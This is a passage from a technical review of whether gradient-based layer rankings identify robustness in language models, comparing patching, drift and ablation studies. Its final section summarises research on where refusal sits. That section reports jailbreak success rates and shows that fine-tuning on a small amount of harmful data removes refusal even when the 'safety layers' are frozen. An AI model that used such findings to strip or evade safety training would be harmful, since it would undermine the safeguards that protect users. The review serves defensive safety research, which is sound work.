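Averaging over more texts reduces that kind of instability, but it can't remove an error that recurs in every text. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that many errors do recur. They measured the actual effect of patching some attention heads on a set of calibration prompts, averaged each head's error, and used the result to correct the average estimates on new prompts. On factual recall, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in two Qwen models, so most of the original error was systematic.

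The same correction raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured the heads with the largest estimates, whose errors need not resemble those on other prompts. A related experiment on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B supports this explanation. They used some of the 256 real patches per layer to measure a small representative sample and calculate a correction for all the unmeasured neurons, and the rest to check the largest estimates. This cut the error by 17% to 26% compared with checking only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. A correction based on the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings. Spot checks of a layer ranking should therefore include some layers from the middle and bottom.

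### Would a random network give the same ranking?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that takes less compute in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which studied methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. Plain gradients passed, but some popular methods produced nearly the same picture for a random network as for a trained one, so the picture could not be explaining anything the network had learned.

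The check is easy to apply to layer rankings, and it is worth running even for gradient methods that passed it on images, because a layer's score depends on its width and position as well as its weights. RMSNorm makes the embedding's score nearly cancel those of the other modules even when the weights are random. If the embedding and down_proj ranked highest in a randomly initialised LLaMA-2, their rank in the trained model would be weak evidence about robustness.

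The check would run the random network on the same clean and attacked texts, using several random initialisations to show how much the ranking varies by chance. It requires no real patching. Passing it would rule out only one kind of artefact, since a ranking can depend on the trained weights and still be wrong.

### Gradient rankings against exhaustive search

Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *SAFER*, made the most direct comparison between attribution-based layer rankings and the effects of disturbing each layer. They trained small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, a task all the networks solved almost perfectly. They disturbed one layer at a time by setting some of its weights to zero, adding noise to all of them, or making large changes to a few. They ranked the layers by how much this damaged the network's output and used that as the true ranking.

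Next, they computed scores for individual weights and reduced them to one number per layer. The table lists how often each score produced exactly the right order, for disturbances to the weights. Each range covers the three kinds of disturbance, with 1,000 networks for each:

| Type of network | Gradient | Weight times gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layers in sequence | 60–76% | 60–76% | 41–59% | 33–76% |
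| With skip connections | 30–47% | 32–43% | 27–44% | 64–72% |
| Transformers | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% | 7–22% |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that also uses higher powers of the gradient. Its result of 22%, with weights set to zero, was the best of any score on transformers. Yvinec and colleagues conclude that none of the scores is satisfactory for transformers.

The scoring is strict enough that swapping two neighbouring layers makes a ranking wrong, and a random guess at the order of six layers would be right only once in 720 attempts. A score that fails this test could still separate the top half of the layers from the bottom half, which might be enough for compression. But this strictness alone doesn't explain the fall from at least 60% in plain networks to almost zero in transformers. Part of the reason may be that a transformer block contains several layers, so there are more ways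 to get the order wrong.

The method of reducing many scores to one mattered less. On average across all the scores and networks, taking the largest absolute value gave the right order 39.8% of the time, the L2 norm 38.2% and the sum of absolute values 36.1%.

The networks were tiny, and the disturbances were random changes to weights or activations, not inputs, so the experiment is closer to compression than to an adversarial attack. It gives a good reason to distrust an untested layer ranking in a transformer, but it can't show how well attribution sensitivity would work on LLaMA-2.

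### A patching test for robustness rankings

The same kind of comparison is feasible for a real language model under a real attack. For LLaMA-2 7B, or a newer model of similar size, it could work as follows:

1. Attack the model directly and collect 200 film reviews that it classifies correctly in clean form and wrongly after the attack. Keep pairs with equal numbers of tokens, or match them word by word.
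2. In each attacked run, restore the clean output of one matrix at all positions. Record the recovery in logit difference and whether the label is right again.
3. Repeat this with activations from unrelated reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and subtract the result.
4. Rank the 224 matrices by what remains, and compare this order with the ranking by attribution sensitivity and with 1,000 random orders.

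If restoring down_proj in block 2 corrects 30 of the 200 labels and the unrelated activations correct 10, the recovered accuracy is 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points. With the control, the test takes 89,600 forward passes on short texts, plus the computation needed for the attacks.

Comparing single matrices also makes the test more sensitive than comparing module types. With only seven types, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. With 224 matrices, about 0.13 would be enough if they were independent, but matrices in the same block share inputs, so a somewhat higher value would be more convincing. For an engineer who can protect a tenth of the matrices, it is easier to interpret the overlap between the 22 with the highest gradient scores and the 22 with the largest measured effects. Two random sets of 22 would have about two matrices in common.

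A gradient ranking should predict recovery better than a random order, which is an easy baseline to beat. It should also do better than listing the blocks from last to first, which might predict recovery fairly well because late layers carry the clean results of earlier ones.

Restoring matrices one at a time could also recover almost no accuracy if the attack spreads its damage over many layers. The researcher can then restore the top 22 matrices from each ranking as a group and compare how much accuracy each group recovers. If the gradient ranking's top 22 do no better than 22 chosen at random from the same blocks, the ranking has failed to locate the layers that carry robustness.

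The test uses only successful attacks, so it finds the layers that pass on an attack's effects. It would miss layers like module C in the toy classifier, which the attack leaves unchanged but the model needs in order to resist it. To find those layers, the researcher would take the failed attacks, remove or compress one matrix at a time, check that the clean review still gets the right label, and count how many of those attacks now succeed.

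## Do other measurements point to the same layers?

Researchers have also looked for the layers behind robustness without attribution scores. Some measured how far altered text moves a model's hidden states, while others damaged or restored parts of the network and observed how the output changed. Most compared blocks at different depths, whereas the LLaMA-2 ranking compares module types, so only a few of their results apply directly to the embedding or down_proj. Most also used typos and other noise instead of adversarial attacks.

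### Early studies of depth

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, GPT-2 and T5 models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. They altered the inputs in eight ways, such as dropping nouns, swapping words or changing characters. At each block, they trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hidden state, then measured how much its accuracy fell on altered text. Accuracy fell most at the later blocks in BERT and at the early blocks in GPT-2. T5 resembled GPT-2, though some of its middle blocks were affected too.

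The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 is less certain than it sounds. Elsewhere in the same paper, Neerudu and colleagues name both the first and the last blocks of BERT as the most sensitive. They also plot only the three most affected blocks in each case, so readers can't tell whether the fourth was much less affected.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes. They replaced single tokens in 500 film reviews with their nearest neighbours in BERT's embedding table, and kept the five replacements per review that moved the embeddings least. Most of these involved punctuation or numbers. The distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth until the last block, where it fell. The researchers attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last block to sentiment classification.

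Swapping a comma for a semicolon should almost never change whether a review is positive, so these edits are nearly the harmless-edit control needed for measuring attribution sensitivity. They show that a large change in BERT's late blocks is not evidence that an attack has worked.

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, altered the model's weights instead of its input text. They used DistilBERT, a six-block compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to find the names of people, places and organisations. They tested six layers one at a time: the positional embedding, the two MLP matrices in the first block, the two in the last block, and the output layer. On each layer, they tried removing the smallest weights, keeping only the signs of the weights, adding noise, flipping signs and shuffling the weights.

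The early layers were the most fragile. When Jankowski and colleagues kept only the signs of an early layer's weights and then removed the smallest weights, predictions quickly became almost random. The deepest layers still worked well after the same treatment, even with most of their weights removed. Shuffling the positive weights among themselves and the negative weights among themselves had almost no effect on the later layers.

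This experiment is the closest of these to compression, but it used only clean text. An early layer may be fragile because every later block depends on its output, even when the input hasn't been attacked. The positional embedding, which encodes each token's place in the sentence, is also a different table from the token embedding that ranks first in LLaMA-2.

### A model can drift further and still be more robust

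Labiosa and colleagues measured drift in five newer models on mathematics problems with typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar noise. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the average hidden state on clean text and on altered text, so 0 means no change of direction. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, drift was largest at the embedding and in the early blocks, and had fallen by 21% to 60% by the last block. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, drift started small and grew with depth, though homophones were a partial exception.

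The shape of this profile hardly depended on the task. In the two models checked, the rank correlation between profiles on three very different benchmarks was above 0.95. Asante and colleagues, however, argue that the important layers depend on the task. Both could be right, since one result is about blocks and the other about module types. Still, the stable profiles are another reason to suspect that a few odd MNLI questions shaped the 7B ranking.

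Drift predicted robustness poorly. On three other kinds of typo, Llama-3-8B drifted more at the last block than Phi-3.5 did (0.066 to 0.105, compared with 0.016 to 0.023), but it kept more of its correct answers (87% to 90%, compared with 60% to 72%).

Labiosa and colleagues also restored the clean hidden state in one block at a time. In Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, this corrected the most answers when the block was among roughly the first eight of 32. The rank correlation between a block's drift and the number of answers it recovered was between −0.72 and −0.88, so blocks that drifted more tended to recover fewer answers when restored. But neighbouring blocks behave so similarly that these correlations are based on the equivalent of three to five independent observations.

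Part of the advantage of early blocks may come from the procedure. These models generate solutions token by token, and if the patch covers only the prompt, each new token can still attend to the corrupted keys and values from the blocks below the patch. The share of corrupted keys and values that remains rises with the depth of the patch, from almost none at block 1 to nearly all at block 30. The Phi-3.5 result is also puzzling, because both drift and recovery are supposed to be highest early in that model, which would normally produce a positive correlation.

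Training a block to cope with noise gave quite different results from restoring its clean state. Labiosa and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the weights, in a few neighbouring blocks at a time. In Llama-3-8B, adapters in blocks 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on noisy text by 6.4 points, while adapters in the last five blocks raised it by 1.1. Their explanation is that a change to an early block disturbs everything after it, including computations that were working.

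### An attack compared with random edits

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They measured the effect on the output in four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. For the smallest GPT-2, they also compared hidden states using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

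CKA compares two tables of activations that have one row per token and one column per dimension. Let A be the clean table and B the altered one, each with its column means subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. With a single column, it is the squared correlation: if an activation is 1, 2, 3 at three tokens on clean text and 1, 3, 2 on altered text, the CKA is 0.25. If it becomes 2, 4, 6, the CKA is still 1, because CKA ignores overall scale. Attribution sensitivity does the reverse, registering a change in size and missing a change of direction that leaves the size alone.

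Chan and colleagues left the embedding out of this comparison because it directly reflects the altered input. The same objection undermines its first place in the LLaMA-2 ranking. CKA generally fell as they altered more of the text. It was lowest for random characters and typos, but these often change the number of tokens, so corresponding rows of the two tables may no longer represent the same words. They used CKA to compare kinds of alteration and did not rank the blocks by it.

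They also ran a real attack. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. In their version, the attack picks positions at random, uses the gradient to find 50 candidates for each one, tries them, and keeps the token that raises the loss most. As a control, they put random tokens at the positions the attack had changed. These are the average losses for the smallest GPT-2:

| Tokens changed (at most) | Clean | Random tokens | HotFlip |
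|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |

HotFlip did more harm in all six models than the control, which put random tokens at the same positions. At 30%, HotFlip also moved GPT-2's hidden states further from their clean values than the control did. But the random tokens raised the loss 61% to 65% as much as HotFlip did, so much of a layer's reaction to an attack like this probably has little to do with the attacker's choice of words. Because random tokens also destroy a passage's meaning, a study of robustness would still need a second control that uses harmless synonyms.

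The study's most specific result about components concerns copying heads, attention heads that make the model more likely to output the tokens they attend to. Chan and colleagues scored each head by passing token embeddings through its value and output matrices and converting the results into predictions. The copying score is the share of tokens that ranked among the top five predictions from their own embeddings. They then replaced each head's output in an altered run with its output from the clean run and measured how much of the increase in loss this undid.

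Across the 144 heads, the copying score correlated with recovery at 0.736 after random token substitution and 0.603 after shuffling. In a separate analysis with one average per head, the correlation for token substitution was still 0.733 after controlling for the head's block and the size of its weights. Chan and colleagues do not conclude that copying causes the recovery. Heads with high copying scores may have more influence on the output in general, and the analysis covers only one small model.

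The heads whose attention changed were mostly different from those with high recovery. Induction heads continue a sequence that has appeared before, and heads with higher induction scores tended to spread their attention more after token substitution (a correlation of 0.571). But the induction score had a correlation of −0.153 with recovery. The copying score had a correlation of 0.134 with the increase in attention spread and 0.736 with recovery.

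Copying depends on v_proj and o_proj, yet o_proj came last in the average rankings for all four LLaMA-2 Base and Chat models. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Chan and colleagues compared heads only with other heads, not with MLPs. But the role of o_proj in copying is a reason not to assume it is safe to compress just because its sensitivity is low.

### How models recover from corrupted text

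A model can withstand an edit because the altered words don't matter, or because later computation compensates for the change. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied the second possibility. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers and checked whether the models still predicted the next one. The ten-block model was right 95% of the time when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, and 67% of the time when they replaced 30%.

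To find where the recovery takes place, they applied activation patching to groups of positions. They restored the clean hidden states in a corrupted run one block at a time, first only at the corrupted positions and then only at the others. They divided the size of each change in the right answer's score by the number of positions restored.

After the first block, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth block, restoring an uncorrupted position had the larger effect. In the late blocks, nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Garg and Beck found the same pattern in five language models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on questions with misspelled or replaced words. The depth at which this reversal occurred varied with the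 task.

Both ends of this pattern follow from the design of a transformer. Restoring the uncorrupted positions before the first block does nothing, because they are identical in the two runs. After the last block, the model uses only the final position, so restoring any other position there has no effect. A model that repaired nothing would show the same two extremes, so only the depth of the reversal is informative. In the small model, the effects of corruption had moved to other positions before the halfway point, so restoring the corrupted positions in a late block would achieve little, however much they had drifted.

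The hidden states at the final position give better evidence of repair. In the ten-block model, their cosine similarity to the clean states stayed around 0.95 when the model answered correctly and fell to about 0.40 by the last block when it failed. In the large language models, the gap in similarity between correct and incorrect answers was often much smaller, especially on multiple-choice questions.

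No single block seems to be responsible for the models' recovery from corruption. When Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one block attend equally to every earlier position, accuracy with 30% corruption averaged 65.0% across ten blocks, compared with 67.0% in the intact model. One block could still account for a loss of up to 20 points if the others had no effect. These small models have no MLPs, so they recover without a down_proj matrix, though number sequences are much more predictable than ordinary text.

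In another experiment, they moved the final position's hidden state from its clean value towards its corrupted one and compared the actual change in the answer's score with the gradient's linear estimate. The estimate was close a quarter of the way along. With the full change at a late block, its error was six to eight times as large for inputs the model got wrong as for those it got right. Attribution patching relies on the same kind of estimate, so its scores are probably least accurate for successful attacks, which are the cases a robustness study needs to explain.

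Training can improve the repair. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned the ten-block model on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to 50% only at 90% corruption, compared with 40% corruption before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed, and the error of the straight-line estimate shrank. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on corrupted text also generally helped, but the gains depended on the task and the type of corruption.

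### Tests of MLPs

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to typos. These neurons supply the input to down_proj, so the study is the closest thing to independent evidence about that matrix. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". A typo might turn "young" into "youneg", which also splits it into two tokens. To separate the two effects, Tsuji and colleagues added a third version, spelled correctly but with the same number of tokens as the typo version. They kept the 0.5% of neurons whose activity rose most with the typo compared with both correctly spelled versions.

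All the models had many typo neurons in their middle blocks. Gemma 2 also had many in the early blocks, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the late ones. Switching them off in Gemma 2 did more damage than switching off random neurons:

| Model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy with a typo | Accuracy drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 86% | 14 |
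| | Random | 98% | 87% | 11 |
| | Typo | 84% | 73% | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100% | 93% | 7 |
| | Random | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| | Typo | 93% | 90% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| | Random | 98% | 94% | 4 |
| | Typo | 96% | 91% | 5 |

Damaging these neurons lowered accuracy at least as much on clean text as on text with typos, so it made the models worse overall without making them especially vulnerable to typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons also help with general features of language. However, they had chosen questions that each model answered correctly in clean form, so clean accuracy could only go down.

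Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) compared attention with MLPs in *Fragile Reasoning*. They changed names or number formats (such as "$5" to "5 dollars") in 677 mathematics problems. These changes turned right answers into wrong ones on 45% of the problems in Mistral-7B, 34% in Llama-3-8B and 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. For 60 failures per model, the researchers then set the output of either attention or the MLP to zero, one block at a time, and checked whether the right answer came back.

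In Mistral, removing attention in at least one block corrected 27 of the 60 failures, and removing an MLP corrected 21. In Qwen2.5, removing an MLP corrected 29 and removing attention corrected 24. In Llama-3, removing attention worked in an average of 5.8 blocks per problem, compared with 5.0 for MLPs. These gaps are small, and some of the corrections may be luck, because each failure had 28 or 32 chances to be corrected by each kind of removal and there was no control that disrupted the model at random. If removing an MLP repairs an answer, that MLP was passing on the damage, but the model may still need it to resist other edits.

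### Comparison with the LLaMA-2 ranking

| Study | Models | Alteration | Measure | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neerudu and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2, T5 | Dropped, swapped or changed words and characters | Accuracy lost by a classifier at each block | Late blocks in BERT, early blocks in GPT-2 and T5 |
| Conti and colleagues | BERT | Nearest-token swaps | Distance between hidden states | Late blocks, except the last |
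| Jankowski and colleagues | DistilBERT | Damaged weights, clean text | Task performance | Early layers |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Gemma-2 | Typos and similar noise | Drift in direction | Embedding and early blocks |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Typos and similar noise | Drift in direction | Late blocks |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Llama-3 | Typos and similar noise | Answers recovered by patching | Early blocks |
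| Chan and colleagues | GPT-2 | Random or shuffled tokens | Loss recovered by patching heads | Copying heads |
| Garg and Beck | Small transformers, five language models | Replaced numbers or words, misspellings | Effect of patching by position | Corrupted positions early, final position late |
| Tsuji and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Typos | Rise in MLP neuron activity | Middle blocks, plus early or late ones |
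| Han and colleagues | Mistral, Llama-3, Qwen2.5 | Names and number formats | Answers corrected by removal | Attention in Mistral and Llama-3, MLPs in Qwen2.5 |

The embedding ranks first in attribution sensitivity, which fits the early drift in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2 and the large effect of restoring corrupted positions after the first block. This is weak evidence, because any edit to the text enters the model at the embedding. The drift results for Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 conflict with this ranking. The two measures may disagree because drift is averaged over all tokens, which dilutes a change at a few of them, while attribution sensitivity also depends on the gradient.

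These studies offer hardly any comparison for down_proj, because none of them separates it from gate_proj and up_proj under altered text. The typo neurons suggest that its input matters for altered text, but also for clean text. MLPs seem to matter more than attention in some models but not in others.

Separate studies agree most closely on the depth of the layers that matter in Llama-3-8B. Labiosa and colleagues recovered the most answers by restoring roughly its first eight blocks. Han and colleagues could correct 43 of its 60 failures by patching, compared with 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5. Their tests led them to choose blocks 3 to 5 for fine-tuning, which fixed 25 of 222 failures. Both studies used school mathematics problems with accidental kinds of noise, so it is still unknown whether the same blocks matter under a deliberate attack.

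## Does resistance to jailbreaks sit in particular layers?

Researchers disagree about which blocks make chat models refuse harmful requests, placing them near the start, in the middle or near the end of the network, sometimes for the same model. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how they tested. Tests that alter the model's weights mostly identify blocks in the first half of the network, but protecting the blocks they identify does not reliably protect refusal.

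### A band that separates harmful questions from harmless ones

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) put every question into the same template, so the prompt always ended with the same token. The vector for that token starts out identical for every question, so any later difference must come from information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens.

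They drew 500 random pairs from 100 normal and 100 malicious questions. At each block, they averaged

∠(normal, malicious) − ∠(normal, another normal)

where ∠ is the angle between the two last-token vectors. In the first few blocks this gap was close to zero. It began to widen some way into the network and then levelled off. The blocks where it widened gave a rough location for what they call safety layers.

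To find the edges of the range, they multiplied all the weights in a series of consecutive blocks by a constant and counted refusals. They tested 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as how to "kill" a computer process, because the models already refused nearly all harmful questions. Llama-2 7B normally refused 169 of the 721. It refused 227 with blocks 9 to 13 scaled up by 15%, 237 with blocks 9 to 14, and only 218 with blocks 9 to 15, so they set the upper edge at 14. Extending the range down to block 6 raised the count to 297, but including block 5 cut it to 189.

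They then fine-tuned each model on harmless conversations, which is known to weaken refusal, with and without freezing the safety layers. The last three columns show how many of 520 harmful questions each model was willing to answer:

| Model | Blocks | Safety layers | Before fine-tuning | All blocks trained | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% |
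| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% |

Freezing other blocks was much less effective. Llama-3-8B answered 59.4% of the harmful questions after training with blocks 0 to 5 frozen, and 37.3% with blocks 13 to 31 frozen, even though that range has 19 blocks and the safety layers span only 7.

This is good evidence that the position of the frozen blocks matters for this kind of training. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because Li and colleagues tested plain harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. They studied four models, none with more than 8 billion weights, and used only 200 questions to find the gap. The edges are also less certain than they look. In Llama-2, upper edges of 13 and 14 differ by only ten refusals out of 721, and there are no error bars. Because the search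 counts refusals of harmless questions, it may favour blocks that make a model refuse questions containing words like "kill" over blocks that detect real harm.

### Freezing fails when there is more harmful data

Freezing the safety layers gave less protection when Li and colleagues mixed malicious examples into the training data. With 50 malicious examples added to 1,000 normal ones, Llama-2 7B answered 26.0% of harmful questions after ordinary training and 7.9% with the safety layers frozen. With 200 added, the figures were 93.5% and 68.3%.

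*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same four models with 100 purely harmful examples. The models refused at least 92% of harmful requests beforehand, but only 0% to 19% afterwards with the published safety layers frozen. Freezing the same number of blocks elsewhere preserved refusals about as well.

They also used their own method to locate refusal in six other models. After fine-tuning had removed a model's refusals, they copied the original model's hidden state into one block of the damaged model at every step of its answer. Refusal came back abruptly at a certain depth, around blocks 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then froze every block up to 17 and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. The model again refused almost nothing, and refusal came back only when they restored the hidden state at block 27 or 28. The patching result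 was correct for the first damaged model, but it didn't predict which blocks needed protecting, because fine-tuning could do the same damage in later blocks.

Freezing can still help when little of the fine-tuning data is harmful. With five or ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its refusals, and when 5% of a larger training set was harmful, it refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. When 15% was harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data could therefore use freezing against accidental contamination, but not against someone who deliberately chooses harmful data.

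Lee and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in three models without safety training as in their safety-trained versions. It scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91% to 94% of the time in the first group and 95% to 98% in the second. Li and colleagues found no gap between normal and malicious questions in models without safety training, and concluded that this training creates the safety layers. But they measured the gap as an average angle between whole vectors, which can miss a difference that lies along one direction. Safety training may mostly connect an existing distinction to a refusal, rather than create the distinction.

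### Removing and editing early blocks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, also use the term "safety layers", but they identify them by removing blocks. For each of 100 harmful requests, they deleted runs of consecutive blocks until the model gave a harmful answer, then counted how often each block appeared in those runs. The most frequent were mostly early blocks in all four models tested. They chose blocks 4 to 6 for Llama-2 7B and 2 to 6 for Mistral-7B.

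This test can't distinguish a block that detects harm from one that helps the model process the request, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some early blocks are crucial for understanding the prompt.

Their defence gives better evidence. They adjusted the weights of selected blocks so that the hidden states in the last few blocks, when converted into words, would give a refusal. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak averaged:

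| Blocks edited | Jailbreak success | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Editing block 13 worked nearly as well as editing block 4 and reduced helpfulness less, so the experiment favours early and middle blocks over late ones, but not early blocks over middle ones. Earlier blocks should have some advantage anyway, because an edit at block 4 can change the answer through 27 later blocks, compared with five for an edit at block 26.

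Another experiment in the same paper fits the middle band better than the early one. Zhao and colleagues took 50 jailbreak prompts and made a plainly harmful and a harmless version of each, changing as little as possible. All three versions had similar hidden states up to about block 10. From block 11 the harmless version separated from the other two, and the jailbreak stayed close to the plainly harmful version until the late blocks. If blocks 4 to 6 were already distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, the separation should have appeared earlier. Those blocks may instead supply something that later blocks need to make the distinction.

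### Seven jailbreak methods compared

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies disagreed because their samples were small, typically about 100 prompts. They collected 32,507 prompts, including jailbreaks from seven methods, and mapped the last-token vectors of Vicuna-7B at each block. Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks fell outside it. This shift began in the first blocks and was largest in the low and middle ones.

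The results depended on sample size. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a straight line separated the two kinds at block 0, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 of each, about half the jailbreaks fell among the harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues measured how easily each block could be pushed out of the safe region. They moved the vectors of harmful prompts in random directions and recorded the distance at which refusals fell most sharply. This distance grew with depth, which they took to mean that the low blocks are the most vulnerable. But vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, so a shift of 15 units is a large disturbance in block 0 and may be a small one in block 30. To rank the blocks, the distances would first have to be divided by the typical vector length in each block.

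Their defence avoids some of this difficulty. It pulls extreme activation values back towards the average in blocks chosen by an automatic search, which penalises using many blocks. The search chose blocks 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B; 2 and 12 in Llama-2 7B; 2, 11 and 14 in the 40-block Vicuna-13B; and 5 and 14 in a 24-block Qwen model. Against four kinds of jailbreak, the defended Llama-2 resisted 98% of attempts on average. The defended Vicuna-7B, which has had less safety training, resisted every attempt of the kind most similar to the attack used in the search, but only 44% to 76% of the other kinds. The choice of blocks may therefore partly depend on the attack used in the search.

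### Moving refusal into another model

Another approach is to test which weights are enough to create refusal. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested a 28-block Qwen-based pair on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the MLP matrices led the other model to refuse 61 of these prompts, while copying all the attention matrices led it to refuse 8. Copying the MLP matrices also led to refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention.

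MLP matrices hold several times as many weights as attention matrices in these models, which could explain some of the difference. The difference is still large, and it also appeared in a Llama-3.1-8B pair.

They then copied the MLPs in groups of four blocks, adding the most useful remaining group at each step. Blocks 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two model pairs and three sets of prompts, but some of the margins were small. On the 100 prompts, these four blocks alone transferred 13 refusals and blocks 20 to 23 transferred 11. In the Llama pair, blocks 8 to 11 never transferred more than 2 refusals out of 30, and on one set of prompts no group transferred any, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the order.

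The groups also interact. In the Qwen-based pair, six groups transferred 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61. A ranking that scores each group separately can't predict this drop.

### Refusal after different kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, are the closest to the gradient methods used for altered text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers (SFT), by imitating answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe (Ra-SFT), and by learning to prefer one answer over another (ORPO). They then looked for the components behind refusal in each of the nine models:

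1. Using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, replace the residual stream at one block of the harmful run with that from the harmless run. Measure the change in the logit difference between refusing and complying.
2. Keep the five blocks with the largest effects, and use attribution patching to estimate the effect of each attention head and MLP in them.
3. Measure the real effect of patching the MLPs and the five highest-scoring heads.

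The third step was necessary because several MLPs had attribution scores with the opposite sign to their real effects. Relying on the gradients alone would have misidentified components that suppress refusal as ones that promote it. Attribution patching is known to be much less accurate for whole MLPs than for single heads.

The five blocks were late in all three architectures, so the attribution step left out early blocks. Nguyen and colleagues defend this by arguing that early blocks hold ideas about harm left over from pretraining, and that scores there would not show where the model carries out a refusal. This is reasonable if the only question is where the refusal is carried out. But patching the whole residual stream biases the first step towards late blocks, and in eight of the nine models, patching the first block already had a positive effect. The study can compare components within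 the late blocks, but it can't show that early blocks matter less for resisting a jailbreak.

Within those blocks, the most influential component depended on the training method. A positive number means that the component promotes refusal:

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in block 30 (−0.33) | MLP in block 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | MLP in block 39 (−0.44) | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs |
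| Qwen3-8B | MLP in block 32 | MLP in block 31 (−0.36) | MLP in block 32 (+0.48) |

Some of these rankings are unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.93 after Ra-SFT, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. If many components contribute about equally, their order is mostly noise. The training data also differed, with about 11,000 prompts for ORPO and 20,000 for the other methods.

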